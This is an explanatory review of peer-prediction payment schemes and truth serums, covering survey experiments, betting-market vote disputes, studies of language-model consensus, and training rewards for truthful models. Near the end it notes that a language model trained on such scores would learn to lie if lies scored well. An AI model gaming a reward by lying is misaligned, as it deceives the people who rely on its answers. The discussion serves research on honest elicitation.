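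Shnayder and colleagues point out that correlated agreement is safe if the intended evidence produces more excess agreement than any available cue. That is plausible when people are asked whether a photograph shows a dog. But experts often disagree on difficult questions even when they are honest, while everyone can see a headline or the length of a document, so the cue produces more excess agreement on questions that need careful judgment.

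### When occasional checks work better

A few answers from someone the payer trusts can solve the problem. Gao and colleagues imagine a teaching assistant who regrades some of the essays. The assistant may make mistakes, but reads the essays and doesn't coordinate with the students. Similarly, the ministry could ask a few epidemiologists it trusts to examine some of the cities, even though nobody knows the true effect of any closure.

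The payer could combine these checks with peer comparison, or pay a flat fee for every answer it doesn't check. Flat fees work better here. Suppose the payer uses the multi-question rule and sometimes replaces the colleague with a trusted evaluator. Respondents who follow the alphabet earn 50 cents when compared with each other and nothing when compared with the evaluator, while honest respondents earn 8 cents in either case. The group earns more by being honest only if the payer checks over 84% of the answers, and the payer must check even more if honesty takes effort.

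When unchecked answers earn a flat fee, following the alphabet earns only that fee. If the payer multiplies the payments by 1,000, checking one answer in eight makes honesty worth an expected $10 per scored answer (0.125 × 0.08 × $1,000). Respondents don't need to guess what their colleagues will do, so honesty can be a dominant strategy.

Gao and colleagues prove that flat fees require fewer trusted reports than the combined approach whenever the peer method meets a certain condition, which every applicable method they knew of met. They also report that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

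Their paper's subtitle includes the claim that peer prediction "makes things worse". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider this too strong in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They compare methods by how little money each needs to get people to work hard, on a scale from zero, for a method no better than random pay, to one, for a method as good as checking every task. They cite simulations in which peer methods could compete with checking 20% of tasks, provided people were already making a reasonable effort.

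Xu and colleagues assume that people honestly report what they have seen, and measure how much a person's score changes with a small change in effort, whereas Gao and colleagues ask whether the whole group would do better by not looking at all. Peer comparison may therefore be an efficient way to keep a group working if it already makes an effort, but it is a poor defense against a group that has found it can score well without looking.

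### What paid players did

These shortcuts would matter less if people rarely found them. *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao and colleagues, tested whether people find them in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players received private signals and reported them in a game of many rounds. Some were paid under a peer prediction rule and others received fixed pay.

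Payments under the peer prediction rule were meant to encourage honesty, but they gave players a reason to abandon it, and players often ended up coordinating on uninformative answers. Players on fixed pay, who had nothing to gain from either honesty or lying, were honest more often.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out two features of the experiment that limit how well its results apply to real payers. Players only had to report a signal they were given, which took almost no effort. Fixed pay might do much worse if they had to read a long report first. The organizers also told players what each combination of answers would pay, but not that honesty was an equilibrium. A real payer would have every reason to explain that.

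The repeated rounds probably helped too, because players could see which answers had paid well and adjust. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment, by Faltings and others in 2014, in which uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem. That task had many possible answers, so it was harder for people to settle on one without talking. A yes-or-no question put repeatedly to the same panel is closer to the game in which players stopped answering honestly.

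### Votes that settle bets

Some online betting markets use a form of output agreement to decide who has won. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, can hold the bettors' money and pay it out automatically, but it can't determine on its own who won an election or whether a peace deal was reached. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed SchellingCoin to solve this problem. People submit an answer, such as the current price of a currency, and those whose answers fall in the middle half earn a reward. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to paying voters who side with the majority.

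The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever answer stands out. Buterin hoped that the truth would stand out. But if voters expect the majority to choose a false answer, the same reward encourages them to choose it too.

A briber can create that expectation, sometimes without paying anything. Suppose each voter earns $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises $11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. Each voter then faces these payments:

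| | The true answer wins | The false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | $10 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer | $11 from the briber | $10 |

Voting for the false answer pays more in both columns. If everyone therefore votes for it, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. Buterin described this attack in 2015. It works only if voters believe the briber will pay, so the briber may have to deposit enough money to pay them all, but gets the deposit back if the attack succeeds.

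Voters may also have bet on the outcome themselves. A $100 penalty for being in the minority won't deter someone who stands to win $50,000 if the false answer wins the vote. All the peer methods assume that respondents care only about the reward for their answers, and such bets violate that assumption.

The betting site Polymarket settles many of its disputes through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. Someone first proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If others dispute the answer, the question can go to a vote, with more votes for people who have more tokens at stake. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake.

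In March 2025, a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April was settled as "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until April 30. Traders had traded about $7 million on the question. They accused one large holder of casting about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

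Voters who want to be on the winning side have a reason to join a bloc they know holds a quarter of the votes, even though that isn't a majority and even if they think its answer is wrong. The vote alone can't show whether the others were following the bloc or had read the rules differently.

A larger dispute that summer was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Trading passed $200 million, and the question was eventually settled as "no". Polymarket said that credible reports had not reached a consensus that the outfit was a suit. Everyone could see the photographs, so voters had to predict how other voters would apply the word.

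In August 2025, UMA began letting only an approved list of users, including some with good records, propose answers to Polymarket questions. This should reduce careless or premature proposals. Token holders still voted on disputed answers, with votes counted in proportion to their stakes.

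## Do these payments make people more honest?

A reward can change people's answers only if they know something about how it works. Prelec's formula uses logarithms and geometric means, and few survey takers could work out from it that they should answer truthfully. Researchers who test the Bayesian truth serum therefore usually leave the formula out of their instructions. They tell participants that truthful answers will score highest, and often add that an MIT professor invented the method or that the journal *Science* published it.

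Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. Unless participants see their scores as they go, they would presumably answer the same way if the researchers ignored the scores and picked the winners at random. Such a study tests whether people believe the statement and provides little evidence about the payment rule. Lehmann compares it to the "bogus pipeline", a technique in which psychologists connect people to a fake lie detector.

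The statement may also be false, since honesty has the highest expected score only if other people are honest and the theorem's assumptions hold. Lehmann gives the example of a 2019 survey in which experts forecast energy prices. Experts scored well if they predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but got a negative score if they predicted anything in between. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the assumptions had failed.

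### Claiming to recognize invented names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognized from a list that included historical figures, scientific terms and brands. The researchers had made up a third of the items without telling participants.

In the first experiment, 133 people answered questions in university laboratories. The researchers told some of them that truthful answers would score higher on average, and that the top third of scorers would win $25 each. The others were asked to be honest and had a one-in-three chance of winning the same prize in a lottery. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

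The second experiment, run online with 117 students, raised this bonus to 25 cents. It also paid the truth-serum groups for each answer according to that answer's score. After each item, these groups saw how much each of the two possible answers paid. The table shows how many of the invented items participants claimed to recognize.

| | Flat fee or lottery | Flat fee or lottery, plus bonus for claiming | Truth serum | Truth serum, plus bonus for claiming |
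|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

In the first experiment, participants under the truth serum claimed to recognize 57% of the real items, compared with 58% in the lottery group, so they were not simply saying "no" to everything. Some of the remaining false claims were probably sincere. In the second experiment, for example, 54% of the truth-serum group without a bonus claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", which is easy to confuse with "interjection".

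Nobody in the first experiment saw a score until the end, so seeing scores can't explain the difference. In the second experiment, people who earned a bonus for claiming items became more truthful as they saw how much their answers earned, and their false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the survey.

In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the statement about honesty. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, then showed them the payments after each item. The participants claimed to know 19% of the invented items overall. By the last quarter of the survey, they made fewer false claims than either the flat-fee group or the truth-serum group from the second experiment, but only the difference from the flat-fee group was statistically significant.

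This is some evidence that people can learn honesty from the payments alone. But the comparison groups came from another experiment, and the payments were based on the scores of people who had been told that honesty pays. The same formula can reward exaggeration in a different group. In the first experiment, some people earned a bonus for claiming items and had no truth serum. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for these people, claiming an invented item scored 0.23 on average and denying it scored 0.08.

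In a fourth experiment, with 70 people, everyone earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the invented items, while those under the truth serum claimed to know 21%. Everyone had either the oath or the truth serum, so the experiment doesn't show whether the oath helped.

### Saying one would donate

People often say they would give more to a good cause than they actually give. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people online to vote on whether all participants should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. For one group, the majority decision was binding. The others were asked how they would vote if it were, and some of them were also told that the truth serum would score their answers.

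Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee ran a similar experiment with students in 2010, using votes on two public goods. The table gives Lehmann's averages for the two votes.

| Share voting to donate | Binding vote | Hypothetical vote | Hypothetical vote with truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec | 44% | 76% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The truth serum removed nearly all of the exaggeration in one experiment and less than half in the other. The results may be closer than they look, because Weaver and Prelec had only about 28 people per group, which gives their 47% a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. In Barrage and Lee's experiment, warning people about the tendency to exaggerate worked just as well. Lehmann also reports that the truth serum made only women and inexperienced respondents more honest, so it may not help a ministry with a panel of experienced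 epidemiologists.

### Coin flips, surveys and philosophy

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked people to flip coins and roll dice and report the results. They paid extra for reported heads and high rolls, which gave participants a reason to lie. They told some participants that an algorithm could detect truth-telling and that the top third of scorers would earn a 50-cent bonus, and this group's reports came closer to what fair coins and dice produce. According to Lehmann, showing people their scores after each report made little further difference.

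The logic of the truth serum can't explain the effect on coin flips, because it relies on each person's signal being evidence about other people's signals. Someone whose coin lands on tails learns nothing about how other people's coins landed, so the theorem gives them no reason to report it honestly. The statement seems to have made people more honest anyway.

The truth serum had less effect on ordinary survey questions. In a 2022 study by Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Georg Granic, people gave similar answers about their health, well-being and language skills whether they were paid a flat fee or paid using the truth serum. When the researchers selected one answer in advance, which usually leads more people to choose it, the truth serum slightly reduced this bias. It may help mainly when people are tempted to give something other than their honest answer.

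Results on philosophical questions are harder to interpret, because nobody knows what an honest set of answers would look like. In 2021, Philipp Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of seven questions on topics such as torture, moral responsibility and determinism. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the test on 706 people in the UK and found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary pay on any of the seven questions.

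The researchers had planned the study to detect effects about as large as the average in the original, so smaller ones remain possible. They also tested parts of the method separately. In an unplanned comparison, a group that predicted other people's answers but could not earn a bonus differed from the ordinary-pay group on one question. This is weak evidence that thinking about what others believe might lead people to reconsider their own views, whatever they are paid.

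Researchers have also used the truth serum to ask scientists about misconduct. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2012 that it slightly increased the share of psychologists who admitted to questionable research practices. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (2021) used it with PhD candidates, 31% of whom admitted to gift authorship (listing someone as an author who hasn't earned it). The candidates thought that only 42% of those who had done this would admit it, which led to an estimate that 73% had done it. Lehmann objects that similar reasoning in the 2012 study assumes many respondents lie, in which case the truth serum may not reward honesty.

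### Betting on how many people will say "yes"

Baillon wanted a payment rule simple enough to explain, and in 2017 he proposed the *Bayesian market*. Respondents trade an asset whose final value is the share of people who answer "yes", so if 60% say "yes", the asset is worth 60 cents. *Peer betting* is a similar method in which the answer itself is the bet. The payer announces a price, and respondents who answer "yes" buy the asset from the payer at that price, while those who answer "no" sell it to the payer.

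On the school panel, the natural price is 80 cents, which matches the share of "yes" signals that everyone expected beforehand. Someone with a "yes" signal now expects that share to be 85%, so they expect to gain 5 cents by buying and lose 5 by selling. Someone with a "no" signal expects it to be 60%, so they expect to gain 20 cents by selling and lose 20 by buying. If the others answer honestly, both do best by answering honestly too.

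Before seeing any evidence, an honest respondent expects to earn 8 cents (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20), while someone who answers without looking at the evidence expects to earn nothing. If looking takes $10 worth of effort, the payer must multiply the stakes by at least 125. If half the panel guesses, saying "yes" 80% of the time, the share of "yes" answers is less informative about the evidence, and the gain from looking falls to 4 cents.

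The payer doesn't need to know everything the panel believes, but must set the price about right. At 50 cents, every respondent would expect the asset to be worth more than its price, and even those whose true answer is "no" would answer "yes". The payer cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer, but this doesn't stop almost everyone from doing so. If 99% of the panel said "yes", each person who said it would earn 19 cents.

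### Payments that people could understand

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested peer betting without telling participants that honesty was in their interest. They explained how the payments worked, with examples and a quiz in the first of their two studies.

That study measured effort in 210 US students. In each of ten tasks, participants saw two virtual boxes of yellow and blue balls and guessed which box the researchers had chosen beforehand. Before guessing, they could draw a ball from the chosen box, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. One group received a flat fee, another gained or lost 20 pence depending on whether each guess was right, and the third used peer betting.

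People did the counting more often under peer betting than under a flat fee, by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying for correct guesses raised the rate by 23 points. Peer betting therefore produced almost two-thirds as much extra effort, even though its payments depended only on other people's guesses. It could do little to improve honesty, because people in all three groups usually picked the box their ball pointed to.

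The second study asked about behavior that people might prefer to hide. In autumn 2020, 642 students in the UK answered eight questions about risky situations during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. The price of each bet was the share of people who had said "true" the week before. Participants under peer betting were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely than those on a flat fee to admit that a situation had occurred at least once in the past seven days. A second flat-fee group also saw the previous week's figures, and its answers didn't differ significantly from those of the flat-fee group that hadn't seen them.

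When the statements said "at least twice", peer betting had no effect. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to excuse doing something repeatedly, so the small bets may not have made up for the embarrassment.

It is an assumption that more admissions mean more honesty. *More is not always better*, a study of other ways to ask sensitive questions, calls it the "more-is-better assumption". But anyone who expected the bets to make other people more candid could earn money by saying "true" whatever they had done. This incentive is less likely to explain why admissions were still higher in the second week, because the prices then came from people who had already answered under peer betting.

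In another experiment, a similar payment made people no more truthful than simply asking them, according to Lehmann. The payment was a version of the Bayesian market, which Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025) used in *Follow the money, not the majority* mainly to decide which answers to trust. Lehmann thinks the difference in results needs more research because the two methods are so similar.

It is also unclear what participants understood in other trials. According to Lehmann, the peer truth serum slightly improved the quality of students' grading and online workers' reports about themselves when researchers explained its basic features. In 2020, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij tested a market that closed at random and paid according to its own last price. It predicted the share of black balls in an urn as well as an ordinary prediction market did, but so few participants passed the comprehension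 check that many may not have realized the market was unusual.

Choice-matching was also difficult to apply in a survey of Warsaw residents about how much they would pay for new solar panels. The researchers paired this question with one about donating to reforestation, assuming that people who valued one would value the other. Only 54% of those asked believed the two were positively related, and 25% believed the opposite.

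### Are the methods ready to use?

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend these methods yet for science, policy or business. The methods need to produce better answers than simply asking people, which often works well, as it did in the repeated game on Mechanical Turk. Many experiments also pay a bonus only to the top third of scorers, so participants' incentives differ from those the theorems describe.

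The designers are more optimistic. Weaver and Prelec consider the truth serum practical for many surveys and think that explaining it in detail could confuse people or encourage them to game it. Baillon and colleagues agree with Lehmann that unexplained scoring is a serious weakness, but argue that peer betting avoids this problem by using a single question and a simple bet. But Lehmann notes that participants in their second study said they understood less under peer betting.

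Explaining how a payment works can make answers less truthful, even when the payer knows the truth. *Belief Elicitation* describes an experiment on scoring rules that pay in chances of winning a prize. Participants knew the correct probability and only had to report it, but more than 40% of reports were wrong when participants had full information about the incentives. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers describing those incentives.

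That result supports Weaver and Prelec's approach for a single survey. The approach is riskier for a ministry that consults the same epidemiologists every year, because they may eventually notice that honest answers don't always pay best and stop believing the ministry's assurances. Peer betting doesn't depend on that trust, but like the original peer prediction method, it is hard to use on a new question because the ministry has no earlier answers to set the price.

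## When everyone answers honestly, is the result true?

Suppose one of these payments works perfectly, and every epidemiologist on the school panel honestly answers "yes" or "no". The ministry then knows what evidence its panel has, but not whether closing the schools saved lives, because honest epidemiologists could all make the same mistake.

### A mistake in the textbook

Suppose the closure saved nobody, but 90 of 100 panelists estimated its effect with the same textbook formula, which exaggerates what closures achieve. Those 90 got a "yes", while the other ten used a different method and got a "no". Nobody has noticed the error, so everyone holds the same beliefs as on the original panel.

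A panel where the textbook is right and the closure did save lives would give the same reports and so receive the same payments. The original peer prediction method pays an average of about 0.82 for "yes" and 0.64 for "no". The Bayesian truth serum also pays the 10 people with the right answer less than the 90 with the wrong one.

The original example excluded this case by assuming that signals are independent once the truth is fixed. If the claim were false and each of 100 people had a separate 40% chance of a "yes" signal, 90 "yes" signals would practically never occur. With a shared formula they occur easily, so 90 of them provide little more evidence than one. Asking about many cities doesn't help if everyone who applies the formula to the same city gets the same wrong answer.

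Peer methods reward sincerity, and for some purposes that is enough. The Sloan Neuroeconomics Lab at MIT, where Prelec works, describes the Bayesian truth serum as a way to elicit and evaluate subjective opinions. A survey that asks people whether they like a painting needs only honest answers. The ministry also needs its panel to rely on good evidence, such as an accurate textbook, and paying for honesty cannot improve that evidence.

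### The surprisingly popular answer

The ministry is more likely to get the right answer if the ten people who answer "no" know about the error. They expect most colleagues to have missed it, so they might predict that 90% will answer "yes". The people who trust the textbook see little reason for anyone to disagree, and might predict 97%. The panel's average prediction is then about 96% "yes" and 4% "no", but 10% answer "no".

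In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. The Bayesian truth serum uses the same comparison to pay respondents.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people they asked said "yes", probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Those who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, and those who said "no" expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" was therefore less common than predicted, so the method's answer was "no". When they asked the same people whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, "yes" was more common than predicted.

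Giving more weight to confident people would not have corrected the Philadelphia answer, since both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on answers and confidence can always find the truth, even with infinitely many ideal respondents. Their proof uses simplified versions of the two questions. In the Philadelphia version, 95% of people would say "yes" if it were the capital and 67% if it weren't. In the Columbia version, 67% would say "yes" if it were the capital and 17% if it weren't. Respondents know these percentages, but not which case is real.

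| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

The method works in this model because respondents are unsure which case is real, so their predictions fall between the two possible shares. This also happens in the original school panel, where everyone predicts 85% or 60% "yes", while the actual share is 90% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false.

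Like the theorem behind the Bayesian truth serum, this one assumes an infinitely large group with a common prior. Its members must receive signals that are independent given the truth, know how likely each signal is under each possible truth, and calculate correctly. Some of them must also give the wrong answer, because a correct answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts is not more popular than predicted. With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a longer formula that compares the predictions made by each answer's supporters.

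The method still works if people predict the answers for whichever case they think more likely, instead of averaging over both as they ideally would. But Aurélien Baillon points out in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the method gives the same result as a majority vote if nobody has any idea what others think and everyone predicts an even split.

### How well it worked with people

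Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items with known answers. Students and other volunteers judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, and dermatologists classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Art professionals and graduate students guessed the prices of 20th-century artworks. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. On items where people also stated their confidence, it was wrong 24.2% less often than the answer chosen by a confidence-weighted vote.

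The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia. The capitals survey asked about the largest city in each state, which is a good way to find popular wrong answers. The trivia set also contained many questions that most people got wrong, but for 81% of them the online workers' average prediction was close to an even split, which gave the method little information.

The art results show how a majority vote can waste expertise. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel said so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that most artworks are cheap, and the vote in effect counted that fact once for each person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by classifying a work as expensive once about 25% of the panel said it was.

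In all these tests, some respondents could know or recognize the right answer. On the panel where nobody has noticed the textbook error, 90% say "yes", above the average prediction of 82.5%, so the method chooses the false answer. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit and suggest making it explicit by asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence". This wording makes the result easier to defend, but the ministry then gets an answer to a different question.

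Later methods rely less on everyone understanding the situation correctly. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) ask people how probable a claim is and what average answer they expect from the whole group. On the school panel, someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.9 expects an average of 0.825, and someone who gives it 0.4 expects 0.70. Solving the two equations these answers give shows that the average should be 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.60 if it is false. The payer then checks which of these two averages is closer to the actual one.

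In an experiment on the prices of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, this method did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular answer. It can also handle more than two possible answers and some mistakes in individual beliefs. But the method also gets the textbook panel wrong, because the panel's actual average is 0.85. Chen and colleagues assume that most people's information is close to independent, and say this would be a poor assumption in politics if everyone relied on "the same few noisy news sources".

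### Crowds of language models

A payer can cheaply ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, or ask several models, and take the most common answer. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the candidate answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also works when nothing checks the answers.

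The researchers asked five open models from 2025, ranging in size from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, yes-or-no questions of four kinds: facts, common sense, forecasts, and very hard expert questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two settings that control how much its answers vary. It also gave its confidence and predicted how other language models would answer. The researchers combined the answers in five ways, including a majority vote, two rules based on confidence, and the surprisingly popular answer.

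No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single answer. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-oss, majority voting raised accuracy on factual questions from 74% to 80%, but on common-sense questions it lowered accuracy from 63% to 39%. On forecasts, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin. Pooling the answers of all five models, 125 per question, didn't produce a consistent gain either.

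On the 35 expert questions, the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This result is of limited use because the sample is small and the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models answered correctly. The remaining questions tend to have an attractive wrong answer, so reversing almost any of the models' answers would have worked. For example, the opposite of the larger GPT-oss model's majority answer was right about 91% of the time. On the other kinds of question, reversing the surprisingly popular answer did no better than chance.

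The method needs some respondents who know the answer and also know that most others don't. Repeated samples from one model are unlikely to include such a group, because they all come from the same parameters and differ mostly at random. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also used separate prompts to collect answers and predictions, whereas human respondents make their predictions just after choosing an answer.

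Different models can share habits unrelated to knowledge. In a further test, the researchers gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with scores of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The later conference version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, concludes that agreement among models should not count as proof, though it may help flag questions that need more checking.

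### When different models agree

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a more favorable conclusion about agreement. Four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work. Liu then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by Qwen3-235B. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution for 17, compared with 11 when using Qwen's own most common answer. No selection method could have done better, because the other 13 problems had no correct solution among the 12.

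When the panel answered directly, it solved 70% of these problems, while a vote among 32 samples from Qwen alone solved 43%. The panel's stronger models could explain part of that gap, but in a comparison that held accuracy constant, a panel of distinct models still beat repeated samples from one model by 12 to 17 percentage points.

Liu attributes the panel's strong results to different models making more varied mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Errors correlated at 0.47 are still far from independent, so the added variety can't explain the panel's results on its own.

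The number of possible wrong answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. On a competition problem, they can make different mistakes and arrive at different numbers. Liu calculates the chance that all M models on a panel agree on one wrong answer as

sᴹ × (the chance that all M are wrong),

where s is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. For a yes-or-no question, s = 1. The table applies Liu's model to a panel of four, each of which is right 70% of the time.

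| | All four right | All four give the same wrong answer | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, independent errors | 24% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Yes-or-no question, error correlation 0.47 | 48% | 11% | 81% |
| Many possible answers, error correlation 0.47, s = 0.5 | 48% | 0.7% | 99% |

This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Votes on yes-or-no questions are easy to count, which is why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe these questions as the most favorable setting for voting. But these questions also make shared errors as harmful as possible, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

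Liu's panel had the same problem on some science questions. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the four models were right 99.5% of the time when they all agreed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, they all agreed on 26 questions and were right on about 20 of them (76.9%). In one kind of error, every model answered in the unit that textbooks use by default when the question called for another.

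### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Many AI systems use a model's agreement with itself to judge how far to trust its answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this practice using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant asked a model the same question 50 times. On GPQA questions where the full GPT-4.1 gave one answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did.

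Accuracy rose with agreement in every group of results, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for the full GPT-4.1. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

In a small follow-up, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them. Their preferences for certain answer letters alone would have produced about five matches. GPT-4.1 and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 matched on six of 12 questions, which could be chance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger study by Kim and others, in which models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

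Zhang and colleagues also explain why asking the same model again adds so little. They tested five newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series. Nearly all the agreement on wrong answers looked as if each model had fixed probabilities for the possible answers to each question and drew every answer independently from them. Extra samples then identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

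Letting models exchange opinions can make this worse. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their stated probabilities after reading another model's opinion, and used the results to simulate populations of 10,000. For four of the eight, the population ended up assigning high probabilities to false claims, because each exchange raised the average probability slightly and these increases added up.

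### Can agreement itself show who is reliable?

A payer with several models and many questions can study which models tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) uses these patterns of agreement in an inverted version of the surprisingly popular rule.

In one example, two models are always right and two guess at random between two answers. When the accurate models say "yes" and the guessers say "no", a majority vote is tied. The accurate models always agree, so the surprisingly popular rule discounts their agreement as predictable and chooses "no". The inverted rule compares the votes with the votes one would have predicted if each of the other models had given the opposite answer. The accurate models' agreement then counts in their favor, and the rule chooses "yes".

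This differs from reversing the surprisingly popular answer, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did. When all four models in the example answer "yes", both the original rule and the reversed one give "yes".

The gains on real questions were small. With four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, the inverted rule scored 90.0% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 89.3% for majority voting and 91.0% for the best single model. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, it scored 18.7%, compared with 17.2% for majority voting. Another of the paper's methods, which weights each model's vote according to its estimated accuracy, reached 24.8% on those questions.

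The main proof assumes that models' errors are independent. Without that assumption, two models that always agree might both be accurate or might have learned the same mistakes. The inverted rule uses only the pattern of agreement, so it favors them in either case.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be more alike. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and others, which found that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable. A panel of such models could be right more often, but its unanimous errors could be harder to notice.

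Researchers can measure how much models share errors only on questions with known answers. Liu found that the pattern of wrong answers on six tests could predict a panel's accuracy on a seventh to within about two percentage points on average, but the prediction also required the models' accuracy and error correlation on the seventh test. The ministry has no such figures for school closures and would have to borrow them from questions it can check, such as forecasts of next month's infections. Four models might make different errors on those forecasts and still give the same wrong estimate of lives saved, if they all learned about school closures from the same few studies.

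## Can these rewards train language models to be truthful?

Most people in the survey experiments had to take the researchers' word that honesty would be rewarded. A language model is instead trained on the scores themselves, so it will learn to lie if lies score well.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, built a training reward from three roles, which they adapted from a mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. A *source* and a *target* answer the same question independently. An *expert*, which is another language model, then estimates how likely the target's answer was, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. The source's score is

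log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P is the probability the expert gives. The score is positive if the source's answer helped the expert predict what the target said. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's score comes only from its turns as source.

Suppose Amir is the source, Ben is the target, and the expert knows the statistics of the school panel. Before reading Amir's answer, it gives Ben an 80% chance of saying "yes". This rises to 85% if Amir says "yes" and falls to 60% if he says "no". Amir's possible scores are these:

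| Amir's answer | Ben says "yes" | Ben says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | log(0.85/0.80) = 0.06 | log(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 |
| "No" | log(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 | log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 |

If Amir has a "no" signal, he expects a reward of 0.10 for answering honestly and −0.08 for a false "yes". If he has a "yes" signal, he expects 0.01 for honesty and −0.14 for lying. His average reward for honesty is 0.028, which is the mutual information between his answers and Ben's.

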